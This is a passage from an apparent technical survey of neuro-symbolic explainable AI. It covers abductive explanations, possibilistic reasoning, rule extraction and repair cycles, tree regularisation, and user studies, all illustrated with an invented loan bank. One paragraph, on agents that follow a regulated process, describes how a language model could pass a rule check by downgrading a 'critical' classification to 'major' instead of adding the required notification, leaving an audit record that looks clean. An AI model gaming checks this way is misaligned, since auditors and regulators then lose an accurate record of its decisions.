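The first stage uses only the network's final choice of symbol, so it discards the probabilities. In the earlier trace, a past default had a probability of 0.2. Here it would count as "no default". The explanation of the approval would be "steady income and no past default", with no sign that either reading was uncertain.

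Paul and colleagues claim that the combined explanation is minimal for the whole system, provided the inputs are independent. The claim holds if every symbol has only two values, but it can fail if a symbol has more. Suppose the bank's network counts past defaults as "none", "one" or "several", and the program refuses anyone with at least one default. For a file with one default, the second stage looks for pixels that guarantee exactly "one". Fewer pixels might guarantee "one or several", which would be enough for refusal.

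### Tasks, sizes and times

Paul and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of task, with rules written in a system called Scallop. The first was comparing binary numbers. The second was deciding whether a string of handwritten zeros and ones fits a pattern, such as starting with 1, containing two 1s in a row and ending with 0. The third was finding the length of the shortest path from a player to a flag in a game on a five-by-five grid with eight ghosts.

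The table shows averages for five of the six versions they tested. The last column, which can be calculated from the other figures, gives the share of pixels that the second stage kept within the images the first stage selected.

| Task | Images needed | Pixels in the explanation | Time | Pixels kept in those images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two three-digit numbers | 2.5 of 6 | 1,413 of 4,704 | 2 min 4 s | 72% |
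| First pattern, six digits | 1.4 of 6 | 571 of 4,704 | 50 s | 52% |
| First pattern, eight digits | 1.3 of 8 | 885 of 6,272 | 1 min 3 s | 84% |
| Second pattern, ten digits | 3.1 of 10 | 1,422 of 7,840 | 2 min 42 s | 59% |
| Shortest path | 4.4 of 25 | 1,617 of 10,000 | 8 min 13 s | 91% |

Most of the simplification comes from the rules. In the game, the first stage removes more than four fifths of the grid, and the second removes only about a tenth of the pixels in the remaining cells. A reader learns little about how the network recognises ghosts from an explanation that needs 91% of a cell's pixels to guarantee "ghost". The exact percentages are uncertain because the paper's pixel counts don't match its reported percentages for some tasks. For the comparison of numbers, the counts work out to 30% of all pixels, but the paper reports 23%.

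The first pattern needs so few images because most strings fail it at one end. A string that starts with 0 fails whatever its other digits are. In the game's simplest grids, the positions of the player and the flag are enough, but the game's explanation covers only why the path is *at least* a certain length. Showing that a path of that length exists would also require the empty cells along the way.

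The guarantee in the table holds for every possible image. Paul and colleagues also tried a weaker guarantee that covers only images close to the original. This reduced the average explanation in the game to 1,033 pixels but took longer, about 10 minutes.

They compared the results with SHAP, a common method that scores each input's contribution to a prediction. Using SHAP for the second stage took about one second per case but gave no guarantee. When SHAP treated the entire hybrid system as a black box, it took between 8 and 26 minutes on the digit tasks and nearly 21 hours on the game. The pixels it selected were scattered over all the images, including ones that are irrelevant according to the rules. This is good evidence for using a hybrid system's structure when explaining it.

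The comparison with purely neural systems is weaker evidence, because their networks were too large for the exact method, so Paul and colleagues couldn't compare guaranteed explanations of both kinds of system. SHAP's explanations of the neural systems covered 57% to 70% of the pixels on average. The hybrids could use tiny networks, with two hidden layers of 10 neurons for the digits, because the rules handled the rest of the task. The hybrids were also more accurate, at 99.5% to 100% on test data compared with 89% to 99% for the neural systems.

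The selected pixels can also give a false impression of which pixels the network relies on, because the result of any deletion method depends on the order of deletion. Paul and colleagues first try to delete dark pixels and those near the edge, which leaves more of the bright strokes in the middle. They say this improves the explanations, and the pictures are easier to recognise, but the strokes remain partly because of this order.

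The method can't detect reasoning shortcuts either. If a network confuses debt with income, the method would prove just as rigorously that certain pixels guarantee the wrong symbol.

### Possibility instead of probability

A bank that uses DeepProbLog can refuse a loan even when no single reason for refusal is likely to apply. Suppose its program has ten independent grounds for refusal, each with a probability of 0.1. The probability that at least one applies is $1-0.9^{10}\approx0.65$, so the bank refuses the loan, and the trace lists ten reasons, each of which is probably false.

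*П-NeSy* (Baaj and Marquis, 2025) uses degrees of possibility instead. A possibility of 1 means that nothing counts against a statement, and 0 means that it is impossible. The network still produces probabilities, which the system converts to possibilities. For example, if an image has a 0.9 probability of showing a 0 and a 0.1 probability of showing a 1, the possibilities become 1 and 0.1. The system takes the lowest degree when several facts must hold together and the highest when there are alternatives.

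With ten grounds at 0.1 each, refusal has a possibility of only 0.1, while approval has a possibility of 1. For the applicant in the trace above, refusal has a possibility of 0.2, which comes entirely from the reading of past default. The result always depends on a single step, the weakest in the strongest line of reasoning, so it is easier to explain. However, many small doubts never add up to a large one. If the ten probabilities are accurate and independent, 0.65 is the right answer, and the bank would be wrong to ignore it.

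Π-NeSy also handles ignorance differently, drawing no conclusion when several candidates share the highest possibility. Baaj and Marquis report that its calculations require much less computation than DeepProbLog's, because they amount to a kind of matrix multiplication and avoid the hard counting problem.

Π-NeSy's explanations justify a conclusion by the intermediate concepts that the network recognised. Like DeepProbLog's, they don't explain how the network recognised them. But Π-NeSy first trains its network on examples labelled with those concepts, which makes reasoning shortcuts much less likely.

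Rules in Π-NeSy can be uncertain. Each rule has one number for how certain it is that the conclusion follows from the condition, and another for how certain it is that the conclusion fails without the condition. A reader could see from these numbers that the bank treats a past default as strong but not decisive grounds for refusal. ProbLog also lets a developer attach probabilities to a rule's conclusions, so Baaj and Marquis overstate the contrast with DeepProbLog when they say that only its facts can be uncertain. Manhaeve and colleagues also train a program to estimate what share of its examples have random labels.

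### Agents that follow a written process

A language model can replace the network that reads the input and, unlike an ordinary image network, can also write out reasons for its judgements. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) discusses what these reasons are worth when the model works inside a formal process.

Rombach and colleagues take their examples from the manufacture of medicines. If a batch fails a test, staff have to classify the problem, contain it, find its cause and correct it, and someone other than the investigator must approve the correction. In their design, a symbolic model of the process determines which step comes next, and a language model carries it out. To classify a problem, for instance, the language model reads the report and answers "minor", "major" or "critical". A program then checks the answer. If the answer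 breaks a rule, the program rejects it and prompts the language model again, naming the rule.

An auditor who reviews a decision has three questions, and the answers differ in reliability.

| Question | Source of the answer | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Why did this step happen now? | the process model's record | follows from how the system works |
| What evidence did the agent use, and how did it reach its judgement? | the language model's stated reasons | may not match the model's actual computation |
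| Did the answer satisfy the formal rules? | the checking program's record | exact for the rules it checks |

Rombach and colleagues suggest putting all three answers into one report and marking which parts the system guarantees and which are only the language model's account. Without the marks, a reader might trust the fluent middle part as much as the records around it. Their paper sets out a research agenda and has no experiments, so we don't yet know whether auditors would use the marks correctly.

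The process record reliably shows the order of events, but not whether the judgements were right. A program can check that the answer is one of the three permitted words, but it can't check that "minor" is the correct one. Rombach and colleagues acknowledge that the most useful requirements, such as requiring a correction to address the real cause of a problem, are the hardest to verify formally.

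Repeated attempts can make the record misleading too. One rule requires the company to notify regulators of every critical problem. Suppose the language model answers "critical" but leaves out the notification, and the program rejects the answer. The model can then satisfy the rule by adding the notification or by changing its answer to "major", since an "if … then" rule also holds when its first part is false. If it changes the answer, the final result looks the same as if it had classified the problem as major from the start. An auditor could tell the difference only if the system also kept the rejected answer.

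## Can constraint and simplification be combined?

A developer can constrain a network and then simplify it, and the loan example shows why this may be worthwhile. Once the bank enforces its rule, the network refuses everyone with a past default, which changes its decision in row 101 (steady income, no high debt, past default). The two-test tree, which approves applicants with a steady income and no past default, then differs from the network only in row 000, so its fidelity rises from 95% to 97%. The tree still shows no loans to defaulters, and this is now true of the network.

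After a rule is enforced, the three-test tree that applies the bank's own two refusal rules matches the network exactly, whereas a tree needed five tests to match the original network. But enforcing a rule doesn't make every kind of summary simpler. The rule "at least two of the three conditions" matched the original network perfectly, but it is wrong about row 101 for the changed network.

### The repair cycle

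Here the bank knew in advance what to forbid, but it might instead discover a fault only when it reads rules extracted from the network. It could then write a constraint against the fault, retrain the network, and extract rules again to check whether the fault is gone.

Towell and Shavlik used an early form of this cycle in the early 1990s. KBANN turned a set of rules into a network, training adjusted the network to fit examples, and the MofN method turned the result back into rules. The aim was to repair the original rules. When the promoter rules no longer included conformation after training, a biologist would still have had to decide whether the theory was wrong about it or the other conditions had merely made it unnecessary for these examples.

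In *Neuro-symbolic Computation for XAI*, Pisano, Ciatto and colleagues (2020) instead use the cycle to repair the network. Pisano worked with all three researchers behind the 2020 survey, and their prototype combines the survey's two kinds of explanation in one procedure. A program learns one set of rules from the original data (the reference theory) and another from the network's outputs (the explanation theory). If the two differ, the network may have failed to learn something in the data. The developer then adds the missing rule to the loss and retrains the network.

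They tested the prototype on the voting records of 435 members of the US Congress, where the task is to predict a member's party from their votes on 15 topics.

1. They trained a network until it reached 95% accuracy on a fifth of the records, which they had set aside.
2. They extracted four rules from its outputs. Under one of them, a member who opposes a freeze on physicians' fees and supports the budget resolution is a Democrat. A decision tree learned from the original data confirmed that the vote on fees separates the parties best.
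3. They then created a fault on purpose. They trained a new network with a penalty for breaking a false rule, which states that anyone who opposes the freeze is a Republican.
4. They extracted rules again. This time all the rules predicted Republicans, and two of the three listed opposition to the freeze as a condition.

The faulty network's accuracy was 44%. It recognised all 35 Republicans among the records set aside, but only 3 of the 52 Democrats. (The paper prints 32 Democrats, but its other figures fit only 52.)

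Pisano and colleagues never repaired this network, but they argue that repair is feasible because a constraint that can introduce a fault should also be able to remove one. That is plausible, but the test was easy. The fall in accuracy from 95% to 44% was enough to show that something was wrong without any extracted rules, although the rules did help to locate the problem. A fault like the one in row 101, which affects 2% of cases, would have been a harder test.

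Comparing the two sets of rules wouldn't reveal the fault in the bank example. The loan officers approved 55% of applicants in row 101, so rules learned from the bank's files would approve these applicants too. The network learned the files correctly, but the files themselves break the bank's rule. Someone therefore has to compare the extracted rules with the bank's policy as well as with its data. Pisano and colleagues allow for this by letting users add their own rules. They also concede that the comparison can't reveal every learning error unless the rule learner is as good as the network, which would make the network unnecessary.

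### Asking the network directly

*Reasoning About What Has Been Learned* (Wagner, 2022) uses Logic Tensor Networks to run a similar cycle without a surrogate. The user writes a statement as a logical formula, and a program uses the network's outputs to compute how true the formula is on the data. If the value is below a chosen threshold, the user adds the formula to the training objective, and training continues from the saved weights.

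In one experiment, a network had to work out who was an ancestor of whom among 17 people. After the first round it found every true ancestor relation, but more than half of the relations it predicted were false. Queries showed that two rules about when a relation does *not* hold were only about 37% true, which pointed to the cause. Wagner added more rules in three further rounds, and F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.88.

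One of those rules is that if *x* is not a parent of *y*, and *y* is a parent of *z*, then *x* is not an ancestor of *z*. As printed, this is false, because a child's maternal grandmother is not a parent of the child's father but is still the child's ancestor. The rule was probably added in the third round, when the share of correct predictions rose from 46% to 84% and the network began to miss some true ancestors. A better score after retraining therefore doesn't prove that the added rule was right, since a wrong rule can improve the score if it counteracts a larger error.

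Wagner also used the cycle to remove a difference in how a network treated women and men. He generated artificial credit data with 5,000 records for each gender, in which true credit quality didn't depend on gender but errors in the recorded information did. He used SHAP, which scores each input's contribution, to find the inputs that produced the gap. He then divided each gender into five groups by credit quality and added rules requiring equal predictions for matching groups. After retraining, the gap fell from 0.64 to less than 0.001. He calls this figure disparate impact, but he defines that as a ratio that equals 1 when both groups fare equally, so the figure is probably a difference.

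This repair relied on knowing everyone's true credit quality, which is possible only with artificial data. On three real data sets, one of them about repeat offending, Wagner instead grouped people by the network's predictions. He reports that the retrained networks met both his fairness thresholds and were on average 7.1% more accurate than a rival method that also builds fairness into training.

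An unfaithful surrogate can't mislead anyone in this version of the cycle, because the queries use the network's own outputs. But the user has to think of the right question, whereas a tree can reveal a fault that nobody thought to ask about.

### Putting extracted rules back

In *Integrating Symbolic Knowledge and Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Sirocchi and Montagna tried one pass of the cycle on the medical records of 768 women, 35% of whom developed diabetes. They started with a medical protocol of two rules. One predicts diabetes for women with a body mass index of at least 30 and a glucose level of at least 126. The other predicts no diabetes for women with an index of at most 25 and a glucose level of at most 100.

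They built the protocol into a network as small fixed modules, trained the rest of the network, and extracted six rules from it with a decision tree. Four of the six predicted diabetes. They added these four to the protocol, first one at a time and then all together, and trained a new network each time. The table shows four of the networks they compared.

| Rules built into the network | Women with diabetes it found | Healthy women it classified correctly | Accuracy |
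|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 77.3% | 77.1% |
| Protocol | 78.7% | 71.6% | 74.1% |
| Protocol and one extracted rule (very high body mass index) | 82.5% | 71.6% | 75.4% |
| Protocol and all four extracted rules | 76.9% | 77.3% | 77.1% |

The extracted rule in the third row predicts diabetes for any woman with an index above 40.75, even if her glucose is no higher than 121.5. It was right in only 12 of 33 cases, or 36%, which is hardly better than picking women at random. Another extracted rule was right more often but helped the network less. Sirocchi and Montagna conclude that existing measures of a rule's quality don't always predict how the rule will affect a network.

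Part of the gain may also be due to chance. In three separate comparisons, their plain network found 74.6%, 75.4% and 76.5% of the women with diabetes, so a difference of two points means little. The gain of six points is larger, but it comes from the best of five variants.

Nobody corrected the extracted rules before they went back into a network. Sirocchi and Montagna trace the idea to a cycle that Ciatto and colleagues call train–extract–fix–inject, in which an expert checks the rules at the "fix" stage. Without that stage, the cycle may improve predictions, but it provides no way to distinguish a useful discovery from a mistake the network has learned.

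In *Symbolic Knowledge Injection & Extraction for Autonomous Learning*, Magnini (2026) proposes that software agents run the cycle themselves and exchange the rules they extract. He claims that the extracted knowledge becomes more accurate with each cycle, but supports this with an agent design, not an experiment. The diabetes results give no reason to expect steady improvement, because adding all four rules returned the network almost exactly to where it started.

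One step of Magnini's procedure could also introduce errors. If the receiving agent lacks one of the inputs in a rule, it may drop the condition that uses that input. Suppose the bank sends "refuse anyone with high debt and no steady income" to a lender that doesn't record income. The lender would be left with "refuse anyone with high debt", which would exclude applicants like those in row 110, whom the bank approves and who make up 20% of its own applicants.

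### When the surrogate is wrong

When the cycle uses a surrogate, someone reads one model and retrains another, so a repair can go wrong even if every step works as intended. This could happen with the original loan network, before the bank enforces its rule.

An auditor who reads the two-test tree won't see the loans in row 101, so she won't ask for a repair.

She may also try to fix a fault the network doesn't have. The same tree refuses applicants in row 000, who have no steady income, no high debt and no default, but the network approves them. If the bank wants to lend to these people, she might respond to the tree by adding a penalty for refusing anyone without high debt or a past default. The penalty may raise the network's output for row 000 and, through shared weights, shift other outputs, but no decision has to change. If none does, the next two-test tree will be the same and refuse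 row 000 again. If she judged the repair by the tree, she could keep increasing the penalty without ever correcting the tree's error.

The most misleading outcome is a repair that only seems to have worked. Suppose the auditor extracts the 97% tree, which correctly shows loans to some defaulters, and the bank then adds a penalty too weak to change the decision in row 101. The auditor extracts another tree from a fresh sample of 100 applicants. In nearly six out of ten such samples, the 98% tree, which shows no loans to defaulters, fits better than the 97% tree. The surrogate would then no longer show the violation, even though the network's decisions had not changed.

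The remedy is to test both the suspected fault and the repair on the network itself. For the bank, this means running row 101 through the network before and after retraining. When there are many inputs, a solver like those that find abductive explanations could check the rule for every possible applicant, if the network is small enough. A hard layer makes this check unnecessary for the rule as stated.

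### Training a network to be easy to simplify

A developer can also reduce the surrogate's errors by changing the network it imitates. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* that ordinary training doesn't reward a network for being easy to imitate. A short tree fitted afterwards is therefore likely to oversimplify it. But many different weight settings often give similar accuracy, and a short tree may imitate some of the resulting networks much better than others.

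Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, search for such networks by adding a term to the loss:

$$\min_W\;\sum_n \text{loss}\big(y_n,\hat y(x_n,W)\big)+\lambda\,\Omega(W).$$

Here $W$ stands for the network's weights. To find $\Omega(W)$, a program fits a decision tree to the network's current decisions and computes the average number of tests an input passes through before it reaches a leaf. The number $\lambda$ sets how much a short tree matters compared with accurate predictions.

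Gradient descent can't use $\Omega$ directly, because a small change in the weights usually leaves the tree unchanged and occasionally changes it abruptly. Wu and colleagues therefore train a second network to estimate $\Omega$ from the main network's weights, and gradient descent uses this estimate. They train the second network on pairs of weight settings and measured path lengths, typically 50 or 100 pairs, and keep updating it as the main network changes.

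In the loan example, the five-test tree that matches the original network uses 2.13 tests per applicant on average. If the network refused rows 000 and 101, the two-test tree would match it perfectly and use 1.76, because applicants without a steady income need just one test. Suppose the bank adds $\lambda\Omega$ to the average logarithmic loss, its files match the network's probabilities, and training can adjust each row separately. Moving both rows to refusal then raises the average loss by only 0.0007, so a $\lambda$ of 0.002 is enough to make the change worthwhile.

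Once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.0042, the best network decides by steady income alone. A tree with a single test then describes it with perfect fidelity, but the network now lends to every defaulter with a steady income. These defaulters make up 6% of applicants, three times as many as got loans before. The tree no longer hides these loans, but a short, faithful tree can describe a worse policy, so the bank would still need its rule as a constraint.

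To demonstrate the method, Wu and colleagues trained a network on 500 points in a square, divided by a parabola-shaped curve, with some labels near the curve deliberately wrong. They compared tree regularisation with two standard penalties that keep weights small. Neither penalty gave both a small tree and good predictions at any strength. With tree regularisation, the network replaced the curve with horizontal and vertical steps, which a tree can reproduce exactly, and still predicted well.

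They then applied it to networks that process sequences, using a speech task and the prediction of treatment for patients with sepsis or HIV. They report that the regularised networks became easier to follow without losing predictive power, and that trees learned directly from the data were noticeably less accurate.

Rudin's argument that a faithful surrogate can replace the network also applies to tree regularisation. A tree with 97% fidelity can be at most three percentage points less accurate than the network it imitates, so the method may be most useful for finding good trees.

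Sometimes no short tree can describe an accurate network. For such cases, Wu and colleagues (2019) divide the inputs into regions that make sense to experts, such as patients in surgical and other intensive care units, and penalise long trees within each region. The bank could treat people with and without a past default as two regions, since two tests are enough to describe the original network exactly in each region.

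The inputs to Logic Explained Networks, a later design, are yes/no concepts that people can understand. Training pushes each output to depend on only a few of these concepts, so that a short logical formula can describe it. The formula is still a surrogate, so a developer has to check its fidelity to the network, as with a surrogate tree.

### Asking what would have to change

*REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) applies constraints to questions about a network's surrogate, whereas the methods so far apply them to the network itself. The REASONX program translates every path through the surrogate, a decision tree, into linear inequalities. The user adds conditions in the same form, and a solver finds the inputs that satisfy all of them. The answer is also a set of constraints, so the user can build the next question on it.

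Their introductory example is a tree that classifies water as liquid if the room temperature $T_1$ plus the warmth added by a heater, $T_2$, lies between 0 and 100 degrees. Most tools can explain the result only if the user gives both numbers. With REASONX, the user can enter just $T_1=-10$ and learn that the water is liquid for $10<T_2<110$. (The paper states that it stops being liquid at $T_2=100$, but by its own rule the limit is 110.)

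An applicant in row 111 has a steady income, high debt and a past default, and wants to know what would get her a loan from the bank's original network. If the bank uses the two-test tree as the surrogate, the query runs as follows.

1. The only path to approval requires steady income = 1 and past default = 0.
2. She can't undo her default, so the query adds the condition past default = 1.
3. No applicant can satisfy both, so the answer is that nothing she can change would help.

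This answer is wrong because she would get the loan if she paid off her debt and moved to row 101. It becomes correct once the bank enforces its rule.

Even then, with the tree's fidelity at 97%, another answer is still wrong. Someone in row 010, with high debt, no steady income and no default, may ask whether paying off the debt would be enough to get approved. That would move them to row 000, where the tree predicts a rejection but the network would approve them. The tree is wrong about only 3% of applicants, but its answer to this question would be wrong for the 12% in row 010. The answer to a question about a change depends on the row where the applicant would end up, so an error in a rare row can mislead everyone who could move there.

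State and colleagues acknowledge that their answers about a black box hold only if the surrogate's fidelity is high. They also describe measuring fidelity at each leaf. This would give some warning here, because the leaf for applicants without a steady income agrees with the network only 87.5% of the time. The bank can avoid the problem by querying the three-test tree, which matches the constrained network in every row and gives both applicants the right answer.

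## Do people understand logical explanations better?

Both kinds of explanation depend on people being able to read logic, but researchers seldom test whether they can. Stan and colleagues call studies with human subjects "scarce" in the literature they reviewed, and recommend them whenever the stakes are high.

"Understanding" can also mean several things. Suppose a clerk at the loan bank receives the two-test tree, which approves applicants with a steady income and no past default. She may be able to predict the network's decision on the next applicant, or notice that the network has a fault. She may know when to rely on its decision and when to overrule it. Or she may only feel that she understands it. Being able to predict the network's decisions doesn't guarantee that she will notice its faults, since this tree has a fidelity of 95% but leaves out the network's loans to defaulters.

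### Form and length

Researchers often assume that people find disjunctive normal form the easiest logical form to understand. It joins groups of conditions with "or" and uses only "and" inside each group, like the three approval rules extracted from the small loan network. Conjunctive normal form joins the groups with "and" and uses only "or" inside each one. In this form, the bank approves applicants who have a steady income or no high debt, and a steady income or no past default, and no high debt or no past default. Both versions are equivalent to "at least two of the three conditions".

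In *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map*, Booth, Muise and Shah (2019) compared these and several other forms. They asked 25 people at MIT 60 questions each about highway driving, emergency triage and a hand game. Each question described a situation and stated in logic when a program would take a certain action. The participant then decided whether the program would act. They made some of the programs behave oddly so that nobody could answer by common sense alone.

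Participants got 92.6% of the answers right. Neither normal form had a significant effect on accuracy, time or confidence. The length of the formula affected time and confidence but not accuracy, while the subject affected all three. However, the study left out the longest formulas. In pilot tests, people refused to engage with two of the forms because they were too long. One of these lists every permitted combination in full, like the approved rows of the loan table.

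Negating a whole group of conditions, as in "none of" or "not both of", lowered accuracy (p = 0.046). This result is weak on its own, because Booth and colleagues ran 24 such tests, and about one in 20 would be significant by chance alone. But 23 of the 25 participants named "none of" as especially hard. The bank could write its two refusal rules as "approve if none of these apply: a past default; high debt without a steady income". Without "none of", the same policy is "approve if there is no past default, and there is a steady income or no high debt".

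Layout may matter more than logical form. Booth and colleagues cite a 2011 study of credit applications in which 51 non-experts did best with decision tables, and two other studies that found in favour of trees over rules. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017), users who could program answered questions about a model of diabetes risk. They did at least as well with trees as with lists of rules, although the trees were much larger. Some users had trouble with the lists because each rule applies only if no earlier rule does. By the number of tests or conditions, the usual proxy for readability, the lists should have been easier to read.

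### Familiar concepts

The words in a tree can also make it easier or harder to use. Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021), in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, changed TREPAN so that it prefers tests about general concepts. Their version uses an ontology, a formal description of how the concepts in a subject are related, and multiplies the information gain of each test by

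$$\frac{\ln k}{\ln K},$$

where $K$ is the number of concepts in the ontology and $k$ is the number that fall under the concept being tested. In their small example, "entity" keeps 97% of its gain and "loan applicant" only 27%. A feature missing from the ontology gets a gain of zero.

The researchers extracted decision trees from two neural networks, one for loans and one for heart disease. They recruited 63 volunteers, 28 of whom had a PhD, from among students, friends and acquaintances. Participants had to classify a case with the tree, judge whether a given feature could affect a decision, and say what a person could do to change an unfavourable decision.

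| Task | Measure | TREPAN | TREPAN with ontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify a case | Correct answers | 87% | 94% |
| | Time | 43 s | 24 s |
| | Ease of understanding, out of 5 | 4.06 | 4.50 |
| Judge whether a feature matters | Correct answers | 78% | 90% |
| | Time | 28 s | 21 s |
| | Ease of understanding, out of 5 | 3.83 | 4.20 |
| Find a way to change the decision | Correct answers | 49% | 67% |
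| | Time | 117 s | 58 s |

Confidence also rose in the first two tasks. The third task is closest to what a refused applicant needs, and even with the better trees, a third of the answers were wrong. More complex trees also made answers slower and less accurate. This differs from the result of Booth and colleagues, perhaps because some of these trees had up to 30 tests.

The trees with an ontology had almost the same fidelity as the others (92.6% against 92.7% for loans, and 88.2% against 89.2% for heart disease). But the ontology can change what a reader concludes about the network. In one pair of loan trees, the tree with the ontology put gender first because gender is a general concept, and left out credit history and education because the ontology didn't contain them. A reader could easily think that the network decides mainly by gender and ignores credit history.

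The same could happen at the invented bank. Suppose its ontology reduces the gain for steady income to 27% of its original value, but the gains for past default and high debt only to 70%. The gain for steady income then falls from 0.45 to 0.12 bits, for past default from 0.23 to 0.16, and for high debt from 0.19 to 0.13. A tree with one condition per test now starts with past default, although steady income is the best single predictor of the network's decisions.

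### When rules make people worse

An explanation can also make people less accurate. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) measure an explanation's effect as the accuracy on new cases of people who studied it, minus the accuracy of people who learned without it. If the result is negative, the explanation was harmful.

The study used a game with the same structure as noughts and crosses but a different board, so that players wouldn't recognise it. A program learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. Under the two-move rule, players make a move that gives them two "pairs" and leaves the opponent none. A pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. Under the three-move rule, players must also keep track of how the position changes after the opponent's reply.

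Ai and colleagues analysed 58 of 90 people recruited online, leaving out those whose first results were very good or very bad. All practised on the same kinds of positions and saw the correct answers, but only half saw explanations based on the rules. The explanations improved play in positions that could be won in two moves (p = 0.028) and made no difference in those that could be won in one. In positions that needed three moves, the group with explanations played worse afterwards than before (p = 0.005).

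Ai and colleagues explain this with a "cognitive window", which has two limits. The first is the number of possible rule sets a learner might have to search through. For a set of $n$ rules, they calculate this as

$$m^n p^{(1+j)n},$$

where $m$ is the number of rule templates, $p$ the number of basic concepts and $j$ the largest number of conditions in a rule. In the game, this comes to $32^n$. Judging by the participants' written descriptions of their strategies, the online group could handle about two rules and a group of students about four. Four rules give about a million possibilities, while the seven needed for a three-move win give about 34 billion.

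The second limit is that rules help only if applying them takes less effort than solving the problem directly. That would explain the one-move result, because the rule for winning in one move is just to find a winning move.

The evidence for the window is still weak. Ai and colleagues estimated the first limit from the same experiment they used to confirm it. The student group was too small to show a significant effect, and three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had no consistent result. But possible harm matters for extraction, because a reader who receives "at least five of ten" as 252 separate rules could be worse off than with no explanation.

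### Leaving out details

*The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026) tests two ways to shorten long explanations. Removal drops a condition that doesn't help to distinguish the cases at hand. Clustering merges values that lead to the same result, such as "water" and "mud" in a rule about where a flower grows.

Participants saw two examples each of a flower, a mushroom and a cactus with a certain property, along with an explanation of why each example had it. They then decided, without explanations, whether six new specimens of each kind had the property. One group had full explanations, and the other three had explanations shortened by clustering, by removal or by both. The paper reports 99 participants, but its groups add up to 97.

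| Explanation | Participants | Accuracy compared with full explanations | Answer time compared with full explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 19 | higher (p = 0.009) | no significant difference |
| Removal | 15 | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Both | 44 | higher (p = 0.016) | shorter (p = 0.018) |

Saribatur and colleagues conclude that clustering improves understanding and removal reduces effort. The second claim is less certain, because people given only removal were not significantly faster, although with 15 people in that group, the study could easily have missed an effect. People given both were faster than people given only clustering, which gives the claim some support.

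Removing part of a rule is safe only for the cases used to judge that part irrelevant. Suppose a branch of the bank sees only applicants with a steady income. It can then shorten "at least two of the three conditions" to "not both high debt and a past default", which matches the original network for every applicant at that branch. If another branch used the short version for all applicants, the rule would be wrong about rows 010 and 001, which hold 16% of the bank's applicants, so fidelity would fall from 100% to 84%.

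### What the studies measured

The four main studies mostly tested whether people could apply an explanation to a case. The table sorts their measures by the four meanings of understanding.

| Study | Predicting an output | Finding faults | Relying on the model when it is right | Feeling of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booth and colleagues | yes, from a formula | no | no | confidence |
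| Confalonieri and colleagues | yes, but the tree's output | no | no | confidence and ease |
| Ai and colleagues | no, they measured skill at a game | no | no | no |
| Saribatur and colleagues | yes, from a logic program's explanation | no | no | confidence and usefulness |

Only Confalonieri and colleagues used explanations extracted from neural networks, and they counted an answer as correct if it matched the tree. Suppose the bank's clerk reads the two-test tree correctly 94% of the time, and her mistakes are independent of the tree's. Since the tree matches the network 95% of the time, she will predict the network correctly in about 90% of cases (0.94 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.05). In row 101, where the tree and the network disagree, she will be right only when she misreads the tree, so reading it more accurately will make her predictions there worse.

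A better test would measure how well people understand the network itself. The pilot study in *LIMEtree* (2020) did this by showing people a surrogate tree and asking how they expected the black-box model to behave. The paper describes the results as promising.

The studies by Booth and colleagues and by Confalonieri and colleagues also compared one logical explanation with another, so their results can't show whether logic works better than other kinds of explanation. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) provides a more direct comparison. Its 231 participants predicted an agent's decisions more accurately with a decision tree than with a description in ordinary text, but preferred the text. Participants with more computer science experience viewed trees more favourably.

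How people feel about an explanation is a poor guide to how well they can use it. In the study by Saribatur and colleagues, clustering made participants more accurate but not significantly more confident, and they did not find the explanations more useful. In *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (2022), people found trees more satisfying than linear explanations of an image network, but that result doesn't show whether they could use the trees better.

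To test whether people can find faults, researchers would have to plant faults and count how many people found them. If they instead showed each participant 60 of the bank's applicants at random, about three in ten participants would never see anyone from row 101. To test reliance, they would have to show people both right and wrong decisions and record which ones they accepted. Ai and colleagues mention earlier work in which people relied too much on explanations from inaccurate systems. A clear explanation could make this worse by persuading people to accept a wrong decision.

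### Reading a list of satisfied rules

A network trained under rules gives its reader a report of which rules it satisfied or violated. None of the studies above tested whether people understand such reports or compared them with extracted rules, though other studies may have. The results above don't automatically apply to these reports, because a reader can use a tree to work out a decision but usually can't do that with a list of satisfied rules.

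Such a report is also easy to misread. The original loan network satisfies the bank's rule for 98% of applicants but for only 87% of defaulters, the only people the rule restricts. Stan and colleagues recommend recording where each constraint applies as well as how often the network violates it. A user study could test whether readers would notice the difference.

The report may also fail to answer the reader's question. Stan and colleagues point out that US lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit. If an applicant has never defaulted, a report that the bank followed its rule about defaulters doesn't give a reason for the refusal.

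Once the bank enforces its rule, it could compare the two kinds of explanation by how well each helps a clerk predict decisions. A clerk who knows only the rule, and that the bank approves most other applicants, could predict refusal for defaulters and approval for everyone else, and would be right 88% of the time. With the two-test tree, she would be right 97% of the time if she never misread it, but only 91% if she misread it as often as the participants who classified cases with the better trees. Misreading at that rate would remove much of the tree's advantage.
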